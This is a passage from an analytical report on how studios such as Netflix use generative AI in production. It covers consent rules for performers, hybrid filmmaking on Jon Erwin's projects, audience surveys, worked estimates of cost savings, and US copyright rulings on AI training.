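| Changing a performance's emotional tone or delivery | Get written approval and the performer's consent |

The rule that generated material should be temporary mainly determines who has to approve it, and does not ban AI from finished programmes. The collapse in *El Eternauta* and the battles in *The American Experiment* are not temporary, yet Netflix advertises both, so it is clearly willing to approve such uses.

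The rules are least clear for small background items. Cartoon Brew describes incidental posters and signs as low-risk, but also says that anything AI-generated in the final version needs written approval, even a prop. MediaNews4U says only that such items may require clearance. TVBEurope's *Netflix publishes GenAI guidance for creators* says productions should flag early on everything that appears on screen, even in the background. A sensible producer would ask first, because replacing a poster after filming is much harder than printing a different one beforehand.

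**Performers.** A digital replica is a computer-made likeness of a real performer's face, body or voice. Netflix requires the performer's consent for one, with limited exceptions, such as for reshoots, for safety, or when viewers can't recognize the performer. The safety exception might cover a stunt too dangerous for the actor. The reshoot exception could be the broadest, because productions often change scenes after the main shoot.

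Under the guidance, smaller changes can need approval too, such as altering an actor's lips or face to match new, unscripted dialogue. Netflix also warns against borrowing from people who aren't in the production, and gives "Create a character with Meryl Streep's nose" as an example of what to avoid.

A model trained to alter a performer must be specific to one production, and nobody may reuse it on another without approval. InterPositive fits this rule because it makes a separate model for each film or series. The rule should also reassure actors who worry that agreeing to have one shot repaired will put their face into a permanent Netflix tool.

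Productions can't put unreleased Netflix material or personal details of the cast and crew into an AI tool without explicit approval. Netflix recommends tools covered by its business agreements, which bar suppliers from training on the material or reselling it. Even with those tools, a production needs approval to use unreleased footage or a performer's likeness.

InterPositive's method involves training on the dailies, which conflicts with the ordinary rule that tools shouldn't train on production data. A production that uses it presumably needs approval, which should be easier to give now that Netflix owns the company.

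Netflix tells productions not to present invented events as authentic. Its example is a fake news segment in which a real journalist says something they never said. The battles in *The American Experiment* are unlikely to mislead viewers, because there were no film cameras in the 1770s. A documentary about the 1990s would need to use the same technique much more carefully, because viewers could mistake the results for real footage.

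Mark Lezama, a copyright lawyer, argues in Knobbe Martens' *Mark Lezama Discusses Netflix's AI Content Policy with World Trademark Review* that Netflix's guidance works only to the extent that productions follow it. Netflix applies the same rules to suppliers that combine several AI tools. But a small effects company on a tight deadline might use an unapproved program, and Netflix would have trouble finding out.

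Netflix's rules matter most outside the United States. StreamTV Insider's *Netflix publishes partner guidelines for GenAI use in content production* notes that Hollywood's union contracts do not cover many of the 190 countries where Netflix operates. Of the seven productions described above, only *Happy Gilmore 2* and *The American Experiment* are American. In the other countries, these rules, which Netflix can change, may be the main protection a performer has.

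### Whether AI stays at the edges

In its summary of the guidance, Cartoon Brew said AI would, for now, stay in the background and handle "minor tasks".

A good deal of evidence supports this. Crowds and establishing shots mostly provide a setting for the drama, and Netflix hasn't named a series with an AI-written script or an AI-generated lead. The amounts of footage also seem small. If *The American Experiment* runs for five hours, 17 minutes is just under 6% of it, and Netflix chose that series as a showcase.

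The examples Netflix often mentions are less marginal, though. The collapse in *El Eternauta* is a major event on screen, and *Happy Gilmore 2* opens with altered faces. Concept work can also matter, even though it doesn't appear on screen. If a designer picks a set from AI-generated options, the audience sees the resulting set for the whole series.

Netflix also says AI allowed productions to include "key shots and sequences" that they would otherwise have left out. This is hard to check, because a production without AI might have found another way to film the scene. The letter says this happened in "some cases", but on the earnings call the same day Sarandos said "many".

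Kang Yun-sung, a Korean director who appeared with Lee at Busan, said AI had streamlined the filming of his upcoming feature, *The Gulf of Aden*, and replaced some of the effects work. Fewer or simpler shooting days affect the whole crew, including people who don't use AI tools.

Lazzaro reports that Netflix is also building INKubator, an AI animation studio for short programmes. This is the clearest evidence against the idea that AI will play only a minor part in production, but INKubator is a separate operation and is little guide to how Netflix makes its live-action dramas.

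Ortutay and Chapman (2026), in *Netflix posts higher Q3 profit but revenue growth worries pull shares lower*, reported that Peter Rice would replace Bela Bajaria as the person responsible for Netflix's programming on 26 October. Netflix announced the change in the same week as plans to lay off about 6% of its staff. Bajaria's statement in March against replacing people's work was broader than the written guidance, which allows AI to replace union-covered work if the production gets the proper consent.

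For now, AI has a fairly marginal share of screen time in Netflix's dramas and films, but many productions use it. Screen time is also a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs. Crowds and collapsing buildings are minor parts of a story, but making them may have been an effects artist's whole job.

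## Filming actors in generated settings, and generating whole programmes

Netflix mostly adds generated material to conventionally filmed scenes. Jon Erwin, the director who runs Innovative Dreams, has generated most of the setting around his actors. Other filmmakers are starting to leave out the actors as well.

### How hybrid filmmaking works

Erwin's most complete example is *The Old Stories: Moses*, a three-part special for Amazon starring Ben Kingsley. According to the Miami Herald's *Why 'House of David' director thinks AI can save Hollywood jobs*, he shot all of it in one week on a Los Angeles soundstage. Generative AI supplied much of the architecture, the desert and the supernatural events.

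The crew starts with a partial set. For a palace hallway, they put up cardboard boxes where the columns would be and later used AI to cover them with carvings. The boxes gave the actors something to walk around, and presumably also gave the model the position and perspective of each column. The set had room for only 20 extras, so the crew used AI to add hundreds more.

To put an actor in a new setting, software has to separate the actor from whatever is behind them. It estimates how much of each pixel belongs to the actor and mixes the two pictures accordingly:

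C = αF + (1 − α)B

- F is the brightness of the actor at that pixel, and B is the brightness of the new background.
- α is the actor's share of the pixel, from 0 to 1.
- C is the brightness in the finished shot.

If a strand of dark hair with a brightness of 40 covers 30% of a pixel, and the new background is a bright sky at 200, the pixel's brightness should be 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 200 = 152. If the software estimates that the hair covers 60%, the brightness is 104, and a dark fringe appears around the actor's head.

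Effects artists used to do this separation mostly by hand, tracing the actor frame by frame, a process called rotoscoping. A ten-second shot has 240 frames. AI has helped with this for years with little objection. Duke University notes that *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, released in March 2022, used Runway's software for rotoscoping and largely escaped criticism for it.

Erwin's method is new mainly in its timing. Editors and AI artists work on the production floor and receive each shot within minutes. They show a near-finished version to the cast and director, who can film another take while everyone is still in costume. On a conventional production, the effects may arrive months later. A director who then notices that an actor was looking at the wrong part of the sky has to accept it or pay to bring the actor back. The quick version probably makes such mistakes easier to catch, though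 small flaws in a generated wall may become obvious only on a cinema screen.

Erwin is clearly building on existing film stages, not replacing them. Luma lists performance capture, which records an actor's movements and expressions as data, as part of the method, and IBC's *Real-Time Hybrid Filmmaking* (2026) also includes LED walls. AFP's July report, carried by The Standard, describes actors working with "no green screen, no motion-capture suit". These descriptions don't necessarily conflict, because software can capture some movement from ordinary video.

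Erwin says an actor's face is "always real" because its small expressions are so intricate. Yet he used AI to make Kingsley look younger as Moses. He seems to require the performance to come from the actor, even if AI changes how the actor looks. Erwin had imagined a bald Moses, but Kingsley's feedback led to weathered hair and a moustache.

### Green screens and LED walls

A green screen makes it much easier to separate the actors from what is behind them, because the software can treat anything in that shade of green as background. But the actors have to imagine the setting, and green light can reflect onto their skin and clothes. Their lighting must also suit a background that may not exist yet.

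An LED wall is a huge screen that displays the setting behind the actors during filming. The actors can see the setting, and light from the wall falls on them, so a sunset gives them an orange glow. Productions such as *The Mandalorian* made the method well known from 2019. The drawback is that the setting has to be ready before the shoot. A virtual art department spent months designing the environments for *The Mandalorian*, and Filmmaker Magazine says an LED wall requires extensive preparation from every department and a bigger team.

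Effects companies also sometimes replace the picture on the wall after filming. On the series *1899*, Framestore had to replace more of the ocean than it expected because the wall's version lacked detail, according to VFX Voice. Scenes in a dining room worked better than expected because closer shots left the background out of focus.

Erwin's method still uses an LED wall but needs less preparation. His team used models from Luma and the Chinese company Kling AI to try 18 versions of the parting of the Red Sea. Kingsley then reacted to a tidal wave on the wall, which surrounded him. Erwin says his team can make the elements of a setting in three or four days instead of ten weeks, so it can work on a setting while filming in it.

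| | Green screen | LED wall | Hybrid, as on *Moses* |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the setting is made | Usually after the shoot | Before the shoot | Before and during the shoot |
| What the actors see | A blank screen | The setting | A partial set, sometimes with an LED wall |
| Light on the actors | Added by lamps | Partly from the wall | From lamps, and from the wall where there is one |
| When the director sees a near-finished shot | Weeks or months later | During filming | Within minutes |
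| Main weakness | Actors have little to react to | Late changes are difficult | Generated details may be wrong or inconsistent |

### *Young Washington*

Erwin's best-known test in cinemas is *Young Washington*, a drama about George Washington's service in the French and Indian War, with Kingsley in the cast. It was shot more conventionally, in Ireland, with extras and rented cannons, and used AI for selected shots. AFP overstates AI's role by calling it the first feature film built on the hybrid approach. In its announcement, Luma names *Moses* as the first project to use the new workflow.

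Erwin told Variety, in an interview republished by Hiru News, that AI augmented about 100 shots, including establishing shots and shots of the cannons firing. A two-hour film often has well over a thousand shots, so these were probably less than a tenth of the total. For a scene in which Washington nearly drowns in an icy river, the crew built a 50-foot pool and filmed close-ups of the actors on a raft with fake ice. The water wasn't cold, so nobody risked freezing. AI helped to create the wider views of the river.

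Erwin also used AI to make a scene he had failed to film during the main shoot. He filmed two Wonder Project employees in street clothes, then used AI to put them in British uniforms and on horseback. For larger crowds in wide shots, he duplicated the extras with older effects methods.

Reviews of the film were mixed. Its Rotten Tomatoes score, the share of reviews that are positive, was 63% in Variety's article and 61% in D'Silva's *Young Washington's Controversial AI Use Explained by Director* (2026), published on the day the film opened. Awards Radar (2026) found the battle scenes competent except for AI that "sticks out", but its main complaint was a dull script. Tan's *George Washington Biopic Slammed for Reportedly Using AI by Viewers and Critics* (2026) quotes one reviewer who saw "unmistakable, hideous generative AI" in the war sequences and another who couldn't tell whether the poor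 effects were AI.

Alexander Burns, a historian of the Continental Army, suspected AI after seeing early clips. He pointed to the lighting and movement, and to a soldier with a percussion cap, a firing device from the 19th century. Erwin replied that some critics had mistaken traditional effects for AI. He may well be right, since a costume department can make the same mistake with a musket, but a shot-by-shot list of where AI was used would be more convincing.

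### What the box office shows

Fortune (2026) reported that the film opened in third place over the Independence Day weekend with nearly $21 million. The Numbers' *Week Domestic Box Office August 14, 2026* (2026) puts its total in the United States and Canada at $47.0 million after 49 days. Only $64,928 of that came in the last week, so the final total is unlikely to be much higher.

AFP's figures imply a production budget of about $20 million. The film did respectably for its size, but ticket sales of "double its budget" don't mean that its backers doubled their money. Cinemas typically keep around half of ticket sales, which would leave about $24 million to cover both the budget and the marketing.

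These earnings are poor evidence of what audiences think of AI. The film had a famous cast, and it came out the day before the country's 250th birthday, when a patriotic story had obvious appeal. TheWrap's *Angel Studios & Wonder Project Set ‘Young Washington’ Presidential Biopic for 2026* reports that the distributor, Angel Studios, started selling tickets before Erwin had filmed anything. The earliest buyers could hardly have been responding to the AI shots, and many later ones probably didn't know about them.

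It is just as hard to tell whether the AI cost the film money. Some people on social media told others not to see it, but nobody knows how many stayed away. Without AI, the film might have lost the river scene, and it might have earned more, less or the same.

The horror film *Backrooms*, whose director, Kane Parsons, would like to abolish generative AI, took $197.5 million in the United States and Canada, over four times as much as *Young Washington*. This is equally weak evidence for the opposite conclusion, because the difference surely has more to do with the films than with their directors' opinions of AI.

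### Programmes that are mostly generated

A film with no real actors depends much more on the AI, so its reception should be more informative. Established studios have produced few such programmes so far.

There is no sign that Lionsgate and Runway had released any of their planned AI-generated shorts by early December. Shorts avoid some of the problems that video models have with longer footage, but using existing franchises adds another, because viewers who know a character well will notice if the face changes between shots.

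Time magazine and the director Darren Aronofsky's AI studio, Primordial Soup, released the first two episodes of *On This Day... 1776* at the end of January 2026. Ars Technica's *Why Darren Aronofsky thought an AI-generated historical docudrama was a good idea* (2026) describes a year-long series of short videos, each about what happened on that date during the American Revolution, with photorealistic AI versions of people such as Washington and Benjamin Franklin. Viewers are likely to be more forgiving of Franklin's face than of Keanu Reeves's, because nobody alive has seen the real Franklin.

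The Tribeca festival in New York, where *Young Washington* premiered, also showed a longer, mostly generated film, *Dreams of Violets*, in 2026. Its selection by a major festival suggests that the programmers thought it worth watching, though festival audiences are unusually willing to try odd things. The AI company Higgsfield has made a feature-length film, *Hell Grind*. Patton (2026), in *The Company Behind AI Film 'Hell Grind' Wants to Teach You*, reports that the company now offers free lessons that include the prompts behind its films. Higgsfield therefore benefits if the film brings in users, even if few people watch it.

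Paul Schrader, who wrote *Taxi Driver*, plans to make *Three Guns at Dawn* with AI-generated characters instead of well-known actors, according to The Playlist's *Paul Schrader Reveals ‘Three Guns At Dawn’ Will Be Made* (2026). TechRadar's *‘There is nothing like human’* reports that Jeffrey Katzenberg, a co-founder of DreamWorks, is starting an AI studio. He thinks AI output was "slop" until a couple of months before his announcement. The AI-generated trailer *The Gifted* won a competition that will put $2.5 million towards a feature. The feature will be much harder to make well, because a trailer can cut away from each character after a few seconds, before any errors appear.

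### What viewers say, and what they do

Surveys find more dislike of AI in films than enthusiasm, but the answers depend heavily on what the AI does. For *U.S. Consumers Are Most Uncomfortable With AI Actors and Screenplays* (2026), the media data company Luminate asked Americans how comfortable they were with various uses. Replacing actors made people most uncomfortable. But more people were comfortable than uncomfortable with AI in visual effects, by 10 percentage points, and in sound effects, by 11. About a third were indifferent to AI in production generally. The article gives no sample size, so small differences such as the 2-point lead for dubbing may be due to chance.

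This is fairly good news for Erwin, who keeps his actors and generates the scenery. It is worse news for Schrader.

In *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist*, Béchard and Kreiman asked 150 Americans to name a favourite work of art and imagine learning that AI had made it without human involvement. More than 62% said they would like it less, while 32% said their feelings wouldn't change and nearly 5% said they would like it more. People found films and television among the least acceptable kinds of art for AI to create.

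The question probably produces a stronger reaction than a new AI film would, because someone who loves *Good Will Hunting* is being asked to give up something they already believe about it, and nobody has that attachment to *Hell Grind*. The question also leaves out the more common case, in which people direct the work and AI helps. In the same survey, 42% of respondents said that people who make art with AI are artists only if they give the AI significant guidance, which was the most popular answer.

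Audience attitudes vary by age, although surveys disagree about how. Luminate's *How U.S. Audiences Feel About Gen AI in Entertainment Content* (2026) found that people aged 55 and over were the least interested in AI-assisted entertainment, while more 13- to 17-year-olds were interested than not. People aged 18 to 24 were far more negative than the 13- to 17-year-olds, with a 58-point gap between the two groups for AI-scripted films and television.

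The Pew Research Center found almost the reverse among adults. Among those under 30, 66% said they would like a painting less if they learned that AI had made it, compared with 36% of those 65 and over. This finding is about paintings rather than films, and disappointment afterwards is different from a lack of interest beforehand. Even so, a studio would be unwise to assume that younger adults will get used to AI.

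None of these surveys measured what people watched or paid for. Experiments come a little closer to measuring behaviour. *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust* varied the quality of AI-generated videos and whether they carried an AI label. The label made the videos seem less authentic but did not directly change viewers' trust or their intention to share them. Viewers only reported whether they intended to share the videos, but the result suggests that people can find a video less authentic without rejecting it.

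*Beauty Is Human (2026)* gives another reason to be careful with viewers' opinions. People shown unlabelled pictures tended to attribute the ones they liked to humans, whatever the actual source. People who said they mainly looked for technical errors did this as much as anyone else, although the researchers had removed obvious defects from the AI pictures. If film viewers behave similarly, they will blame AI for bad shots and credit people with good ones. That would fit some of the argument over *Young Washington*, though the study tested still pictures and involved no purchases.

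The first season of Erwin's series *House of David* contained about 70 AI-generated shots and reached 44 million viewers, who evidently tolerated the shots or didn't notice them. Like box office figures, this viewing figure measures behaviour, but it doesn't show whether people would watch a series with no actors.

A streaming service could get much better evidence by telling a random half of its viewers about the AI in a programme and comparing how many in each half finish it. Netflix already has the programmes and viewers for such a test, though it might be reluctant to publish the result.

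### Objections from filmmakers, and the Academy's rule

Some directors object to generative AI however good the pictures are. Guillermo del Toro, who directed *Frankenstein*, told NPR in 2025 that he would "rather die" than use it. He also compared the arrogance of his film's inventor to that of people in the technology industry who create things without considering the consequences. In The Bulwark's *The Thoughtlessness of AI Filmmaking*, Parsons says of the tools, "It defeats the purpose entirely for me." He directed *Backrooms* for A24 and is one of the studio's most successful directors. A24 is now helping Google develop the technology.

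Better software can't resolve Parsons's objection, because he wants to do the work that it would take away. Directors who use AI mostly reply that they are still doing that work. In *AI Filmmakers Say Humans Need to Be Involved in Productions* (Loving, 2026), the writer and director Eliza McNitt says the tools help her communicate "so much more clearly" with her crew. A generated picture can show a designer what a director has in mind before anyone builds it. That benefit is a good reason to sketch ideas with AI, but it doesn't settle whether generated pictures belong in the finished film.

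In The A.V. Club's *Steven Soderbergh embraces AI while releasing a film about art forgery*, Soderbergh says AI helped him create surreal images for a documentary about John Lennon and Yoko Ono. The images are meant to occupy "a dream space rather than a literal space". This seems one of the easier uses to defend, since no camera could have filmed a dream and nobody should mistake the images for archive footage.

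McNitt and Erwin both insist on human actors. McNitt would also like to see less of Tilly Norwood, a well-known synthetic performer (an AI-generated character that looks human but isn't the likeness of an identifiable actor). Erwin says his casts "love these tools" once they have seen them demonstrated, though he adds that one would have to ask the actors. Asking them directly makes sense because Erwin hires them, which could affect what they tell him.

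The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, makes a similar distinction. Under rules introduced in April 2025, using generative AI neither helps nor harms a film's chances of a nomination, but voters should consider how central humans were to the creative work. In May 2026 the Academy added stricter conditions for the next awards, limiting acting prizes to roles that humans demonstrably performed with their consent and requiring screenplays to have human authors. Generated scenery like that in *Young Washington* doesn't disqualify a film. The characters in *Three Guns at Dawn* couldn't win an acting award under these rules, but Schrader could still be nominated for his writing.

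## What the tools save

Generative AI clearly makes some shots cheaper, but the savings on a whole production are much harder to judge because the companies have published percentages without the underlying budgets. Some of the best-known figures are forecasts that nobody has checked against a finished film.

### Netflix's claim of half the cost

The most widely repeated figure comes from the July earnings call of Netflix (2026). When a Morgan Stanley analyst asked what savings to expect from InterPositive, Ted Sarandos replied that the 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage in *The American Experiment* were made "twice as fast and at half the cost of previous options". He gave no dollar amounts, and Netflix claimed only "a lower cost than traditional methods" in its letter to shareholders.

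Sarandos didn't credit this saving to InterPositive, and he pointed out that Netflix has other AI tools. The figure is therefore weak evidence that InterPositive was worth its price.

It also isn't clear what "previous options" means. Netflix may have compared the AI footage with an effects company's quote, a producer's estimate or the cost of similar scenes in an older series. An effects company would charge a lot for a full battle, but a documentary maker on a tight budget might have spent very little by showing paintings and maps instead.

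Sarandos also said AI had expanded the series in ways that "just wouldn't have been feasible before". If so, Netflix may have spent more on the series because of AI, even if the footage cost half as much as it would have conventionally. If conventional battle footage cost $100,000 a minute, for example, the 17 minutes would cost $1.7 million the old way and $850,000 with AI. A producer who had planned to film the battles conventionally would save $850,000, while one who would otherwise have left them out would spend an extra $850,000 and get a more impressive series.

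"Twice as fast" may not be a benefit separate from the lower cost. If most of the cost is artists' time, halving the hours roughly halves the cost. Sarandos didn't say whether he meant working hours or the time until delivery.

Netflix probably didn't choose a typical example either. On the call, Sarandos gave a cost comparison for only one of the roughly 300 titles. Crowds and historical battles are expensive to film, so they are among the scenes where AI is most likely to save a lot of money. The same is true of the collapsing building in *El Eternauta*. Sarandos told The Guardian that AI cut the cost of that scene to a fraction of the usual amount, according to *AI Video Goes Mainstream*.

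### Failed attempts and corrections

A fair comparison would include computing, software fees, discarded attempts and the time artists spend correcting the results. Netflix hasn't said whether its figure includes them.

Failed attempts alone can make a large difference. Suppose an effects artist charges $10,000 to remove a person from a shot, and an AI attempt costs $1,000, including the time to check it. That looks like a saving of 90%. But when Chen's team tested its system for erasing objects, experts accepted only 59% of the edits. If an artist had to redo the other 41% from scratch, the average cost would be:

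$1,000 + 0.41 × $10,000 = $5,100

The saving falls to 49%. A real production might save more, because an artist can often repair a flawed shot instead of starting again. It might also save less, because a shot that passes in a test of internet videos may not be good enough for a cinema.

### The forecasts by Lionsgate and InterPositive

Press reports in 2024 quoted Lionsgate's Michael Burns as expecting the Runway deal to save "millions and millions of dollars". This is too vague to test, since it could arguably describe saving $5 million on one $100 million film or $50 million a year across the studio. Burns was also speaking at the start of the partnership, before Lionsgate ran into trouble with its custom model.

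InterPositive made much more detailed forecasts in a patent application that Affleck filed in November 2024. The trade publication Deadline obtained the application, and Moneywise's *Ben Affleck says the AI company he just sold to Netflix* repeats many of its figures, including a saving of $7 million on a hypothetical below-the-line budget of $32.1 million. Below-the-line costs cover crew, equipment, sets, effects and other physical production, but not the lead creative talent.

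The application's main forecast is a saving of at least 10% to 20%, but accounts differ on which costs this covers. Moneywise applies it to below-the-line costs, while Beverly Boy's *10 Things to Know About Ben Affleck’s AI Patent Filings*, a production company's blog post, applies it to total production costs. The $7 million example doesn't show which is right. It is about 22% of the below-the-line budget, a little above the range, and would be 14% of the total if the whole film cost $50 million.

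The application also forecasts percentage savings for particular kinds of work. The table applies InterPositive's percentages to invented budgets for two films, each with $32.1 million in below-the-line costs.

| Type of cost | Forecast saving | Effects-heavy film: cost → saving ($ million) | Drama: cost → saving ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual effects | 50% | 8.0 → 4.00 | 2.0 → 1.00 |
| Background actors and stand-ins | 70% | 1.0 → 0.70 | 0.5 → 0.35 |
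| Extra crews filming elsewhere | 40% | 2.0 → 0.80 | 0.5 → 0.20 |
| Art department | 30% | 2.5 → 0.75 | 2.5 → 0.75 |
| Set dressing | 40% | 1.9 → 0.76 | 1.5 → 0.60 |
| Everything else | Not counted here | 16.7 → 0 | 25.1 → 0 |
| **Total** | | **32.1 → 7.01** | **32.1 → 2.90** |

The same forecasts produce a saving of 22% on the effects-heavy film and 9% on the drama. InterPositive's $7 million is therefore arithmetically plausible for a film with many effects, but a poor guide to an average one. According to Beverly Boy, the application also includes a forecast of a 20% shorter shoot, which would reduce some of the other costs.

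The individual percentages are the least reliable part of the patent application. InterPositive was still developing its product when Affleck filed it, and he had an obvious interest in forecasting large savings. Patent examiners don't check such forecasts either.

The application proposes that AI suppliers charge "a fraction of the cost savings as their fee", so a customer would have kept only part of the $7 million anyway. If the fee were a quarter of the savings, the customer would have kept $5.25 million.

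InterPositive used the same approach to estimate that the industry could save $8.43 billion to $16.86 billion, based on the $140.5 billion that major companies spent on content in 2022. That range is exactly 10% to 20% of $84.3 billion, which is 60% of the 2022 spending, so InterPositive probably assumed that 60% of the money went on original productions. It applied its forecast to thousands of titles without adding new evidence that the forecast is right.

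### Outside estimates

The consulting firm McKinsey published more cautious figures in January 2026 in *What AI could mean for film and TV production*. Its researchers interviewed more than 20 people, including studio executives, producers and AI developers. Those trying the tools reported potential productivity gains of 5% to 10% in specific uses. Most of the early benefit came from development and pre-production, where mistakes cost little.

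A few months earlier, McKinsey's *How AI could reinvent film and TV production* had reported that studio executives expected efficiency gains of up to 80% or 90% in visual effects and the creation of 3D objects. The two findings are compatible, because one describes early trials and the other describes expectations for a different kind of work, but the gap between them is a good reason not to treat expectations as results.

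Even a large saving on one task can be small across a whole film. A rough estimate multiplies three numbers:

saving = share of the budget × share of that work AI can do × saving on that work

If effects take 20% of a film's budget and AI halves the cost of half the effects work, the film saves 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5%. Someone could describe the same film as 5% cheaper or as having "effects at half the cost".

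McKinsey also estimates that AI could affect about $10 billion of US spending on original content in 2030, roughly 20% of the total. That figure is the full cost of the affected work, so any saving would be only part of it. If AI cut that cost by a quarter, for example, the saving would be $2.5 billion, or about 5% of US spending on original content.

McKinsey is independent of the studios' publicity departments, but it has an interest in the subject because it advises media companies and sells AI consulting. Its interviewees also included people from Runway and Adobe. Its researchers collected opinions and didn't audit productions.

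Morgan Stanley's estimate is much higher. The bank thinks generative AI could reduce film and television production costs by 30%, according to AI Magazine (2026), which doesn't explain how the bank reached that number. With the formula above, a 30% saving would require AI to halve the cost of 60% of the work on a production, including much of the shoot. That might happen if Jon Erwin's method of filming actors in generated settings became normal. A studio that uses AI only to remove wires and add crowds seems unlikely to save that much.

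One seller of AI services also admits that savings have been hard to achieve. In *The Real AI Revolution in Hollywood Isn't on Screen*, Lai (2026), who works for Google Cloud, argues that individual tools can finish a task in seconds, but that incompatible systems and manual handovers slow down large studios. He recommends AI agents as the solution, so he benefits from this diagnosis. It is still plausible, because if a generated shot takes an hour to make and then waits a week for approval, making it in ten minutes barely shortens the total time.

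### How long Netflix needs to recover $587 million

Netflix's content spending grew from $16.2 billion in 2024 to $17.1 billion in 2025 and could reach $20 billion in 2026, according to Gerut (2026), in *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary*. If InterPositive saved 1% of $20 billion, Netflix would save $200 million a year and recover the $587 million purchase price in about three years:

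years to recover the price = price ÷ (annual spending × share saved) = $587 million ÷ ($20 billion × 0.01) ≈ 2.9

The result depends heavily on the share saved. The last column subtracts running costs for staff and computing, which are guessed at $20 million a year.

| Share of spending saved | Saving per year | Time to recover the price | With running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | $50 million | 11.7 years | 19.6 years |
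| 1% | $200 million | 2.9 years | 3.3 years |
| 5% | $1 billion | 7 months | 7 months |

Netflix could also have invested the $587 million elsewhere. If it required a return of 8% a year, a saving of 1% would recover the price in about three and a half years, and a saving of 0.25% would take about 36 years, ignoring running costs. The purchase would be a bargain if the saving were 5%, but 0.25% would make it a financial mistake, because no video tool is likely to stay useful for 36 years.

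Saving 1% may be harder than it sounds, because the $20 billion also pays for things InterPositive can't make cheaper, such as licences for other companies' programmes and the rights to sports events. Netflix expects live programming alone to account for just over 5% of its content spending. If only half of the $20 billion goes to productions that could use the tools, those productions would need to save 2% on average. For the same reason, Moneywise overstates the saving when it applies a 20% cut to the whole content budget, which it puts at $18 billion, and gets more than $3.5 billion a year.

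Spread over 300 titles, $200 million is about $670,000 each. An expensive series with many effects might save that much, but a small documentary probably couldn't. If the $7 million saving in InterPositive's own example were typical, Netflix would need only 84 productions to recover the price.

The calculation should also count only what InterPositive saves beyond the tools Netflix could rent. If a rented program can remove a wire for $600 and InterPositive can do it for $500, buying the company saved $100 on that shot, even if an artist would have charged $2,000. Netflix could therefore have had a good deal of the saving from AI without buying InterPositive. A saving of around 1% from InterPositive alone is possible but would be a strong result. There is no public evidence yet that Netflix has achieved it.

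### Where the savings go

Sarandos said on the July call that savings "will likely be reinvested into more content". That is consistent with Netflix's spending plans. It expects its content expense, the cost of programmes recorded in its accounts, to grow by about 10% in 2026, compared with an average of 8% over the past five years.

It also means that Netflix may never recover the $587 million through lower spending. Suppose it has $100 million for ten series at $10 million each, and AI reduces the cost of each to $9 million. Netflix could make eleven series for $99 million, make the same ten for $90 million, or spend the $10 million saved on making the ten look better. If it makes an eleventh series, that series must attract subscribers or keep existing ones from leaving for the investment to pay off.

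A company is likely to make more programmes when its budget is growing and each new programme brings in viewers. Netflix's budget is growing, but its viewing hours rose by only 2% in the first half of 2026, so an additional series may mostly take viewers from its other series. Cheaper production can also make a marginal project worth approving. McKinsey's *Lights, camera, algorithm* says AI already allows companies to approve shows that would not have existed a year earlier.

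Budgets are more likely to shrink at a company that wants higher profits and doesn't need more titles. A cinema studio, for example, can't easily double its releases, because each film needs its own marketing and a good release weekend. McKinsey expects US spending on original content to fall by 2% a year without counting AI, which suggests many companies are in this position.

Studios may also spend the savings on better pictures, as they have before. A studio executive told McKinsey that when effects get cheaper, the film "doesn't get cheaper—it looks better". Computer-generated effects made some shots much easier, and studios responded by making more films that depended on them. McKinsey says average blockbuster budgets rose by 30% over two decades. If that figure isn't adjusted for inflation, though, budgets rose more slowly than prices in general, and the precedent is weaker.

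Bargaining power determines whether savings become profit and who gets it. In the United States, seven buyers account for 84% of content spending, and they buy from many production companies, most of them small. If a production company learns to make a $10 million series for $9 million, the buyer may offer $9 million next time. For this reason, McKinsey expects distributors such as Netflix to keep most of the gain.

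The AI suppliers could take the savings themselves if only a few of them have good enough models. The producer Joanna Popper has warned of a future in which "five tech companies suck all of the financial gain out of the industry", according to eWeek's *AI Film Studios Are Challenging Hollywood’s Traditional Production Model*. Unless competition keeps prices low, studios that rent all their tools would be the most exposed to high prices.

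Part of the saving could also go to stars and the owners of popular stories. Jennifer Turner, a former Sony television executive, told Fortune (2025) that streaming companies' competition for customers made productions larger and drove up the cost of rights and talent. Cheaper effects don't reduce an actor's fee, and they could raise it if several studios use their savings to compete for the same actor.

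Netflix's profits can't show how much AI has saved so far. Its operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, rose from 28.2% to 34.6% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to Xinhua's *Netflix Q3 net profit rises nearly 44 pct* (2026). But a tax dispute in Brazil had lowered the 2025 figure, as Marketing Brew's *Netflix reports ‘best ad-sales quarter ever’ despite earnings miss* (2025) explains, and Netflix has since raised prices and gained subscribers. A saving of $200 million would be only about 0.4% of the $51.1 billion in revenue Netflix expects in 2026. Netflix also spreads each programme's cost over several years in its accounts, so a cheaper production in 2026 would affect profits only gradually.

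## Who owns the material that goes in and the film that comes out

A generated shot at half the price is a poor bargain if competitors may copy it or someone else can sue over it. A studio needs to know whether the AI company was allowed to train its model on other people's films, and whether anyone owns what the model makes. These are separate questions under US law, so a studio could use a model trained only on licensed films and still have no copyright in the result.

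### When copying is fair use

Training involves copying, because the developer has to download and store a film before a model can learn from it. Copyright law normally reserves copying for the owner. Fair use is the main exception. It lets a critic quote a book without asking, for example, and AI companies argue that it covers training too. Judges consider four things:

- The purpose of the copying. It helps if the use is "transformative", which roughly means that it does something new and doesn't just replace the original.
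- The kind of work. Films and novels get more protection than collections of facts.
- The amount copied. Training usually takes the whole work.
- The effect on the market for the work, including the market for licences.

There is no formula for combining these, so two reasonable judges can disagree about the same model.

The best-known rulings so far concern text. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup decided in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training the AI model Claude on books was fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, mainly because the authors suing it had little evidence of harm to their sales. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many other cases, because models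 can be used to flood the market with competing work.

In another 2025 case, a judge in Delaware ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on material from its competitor Westlaw. Ross's tool didn't generate anything, so the case is a less direct guide to video models. The appeal was still undecided in mid-2026, when Law360 listed it in *6 Copyright Cases To Watch In The Second Half Of 2026* (2026).

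Copyright owners are trying to persuade other judges to be stricter. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents them, argued in an October brief in the New York litigation against OpenAI that training serves no transformative purpose, and that unpaid training costs owners money because a market for training licences already exists. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count such lost fees. The argument about lost fees is partly circular, since an AI company owes a fee only if training requires permission, but it becomes harder to dismiss as more AI companies pay.
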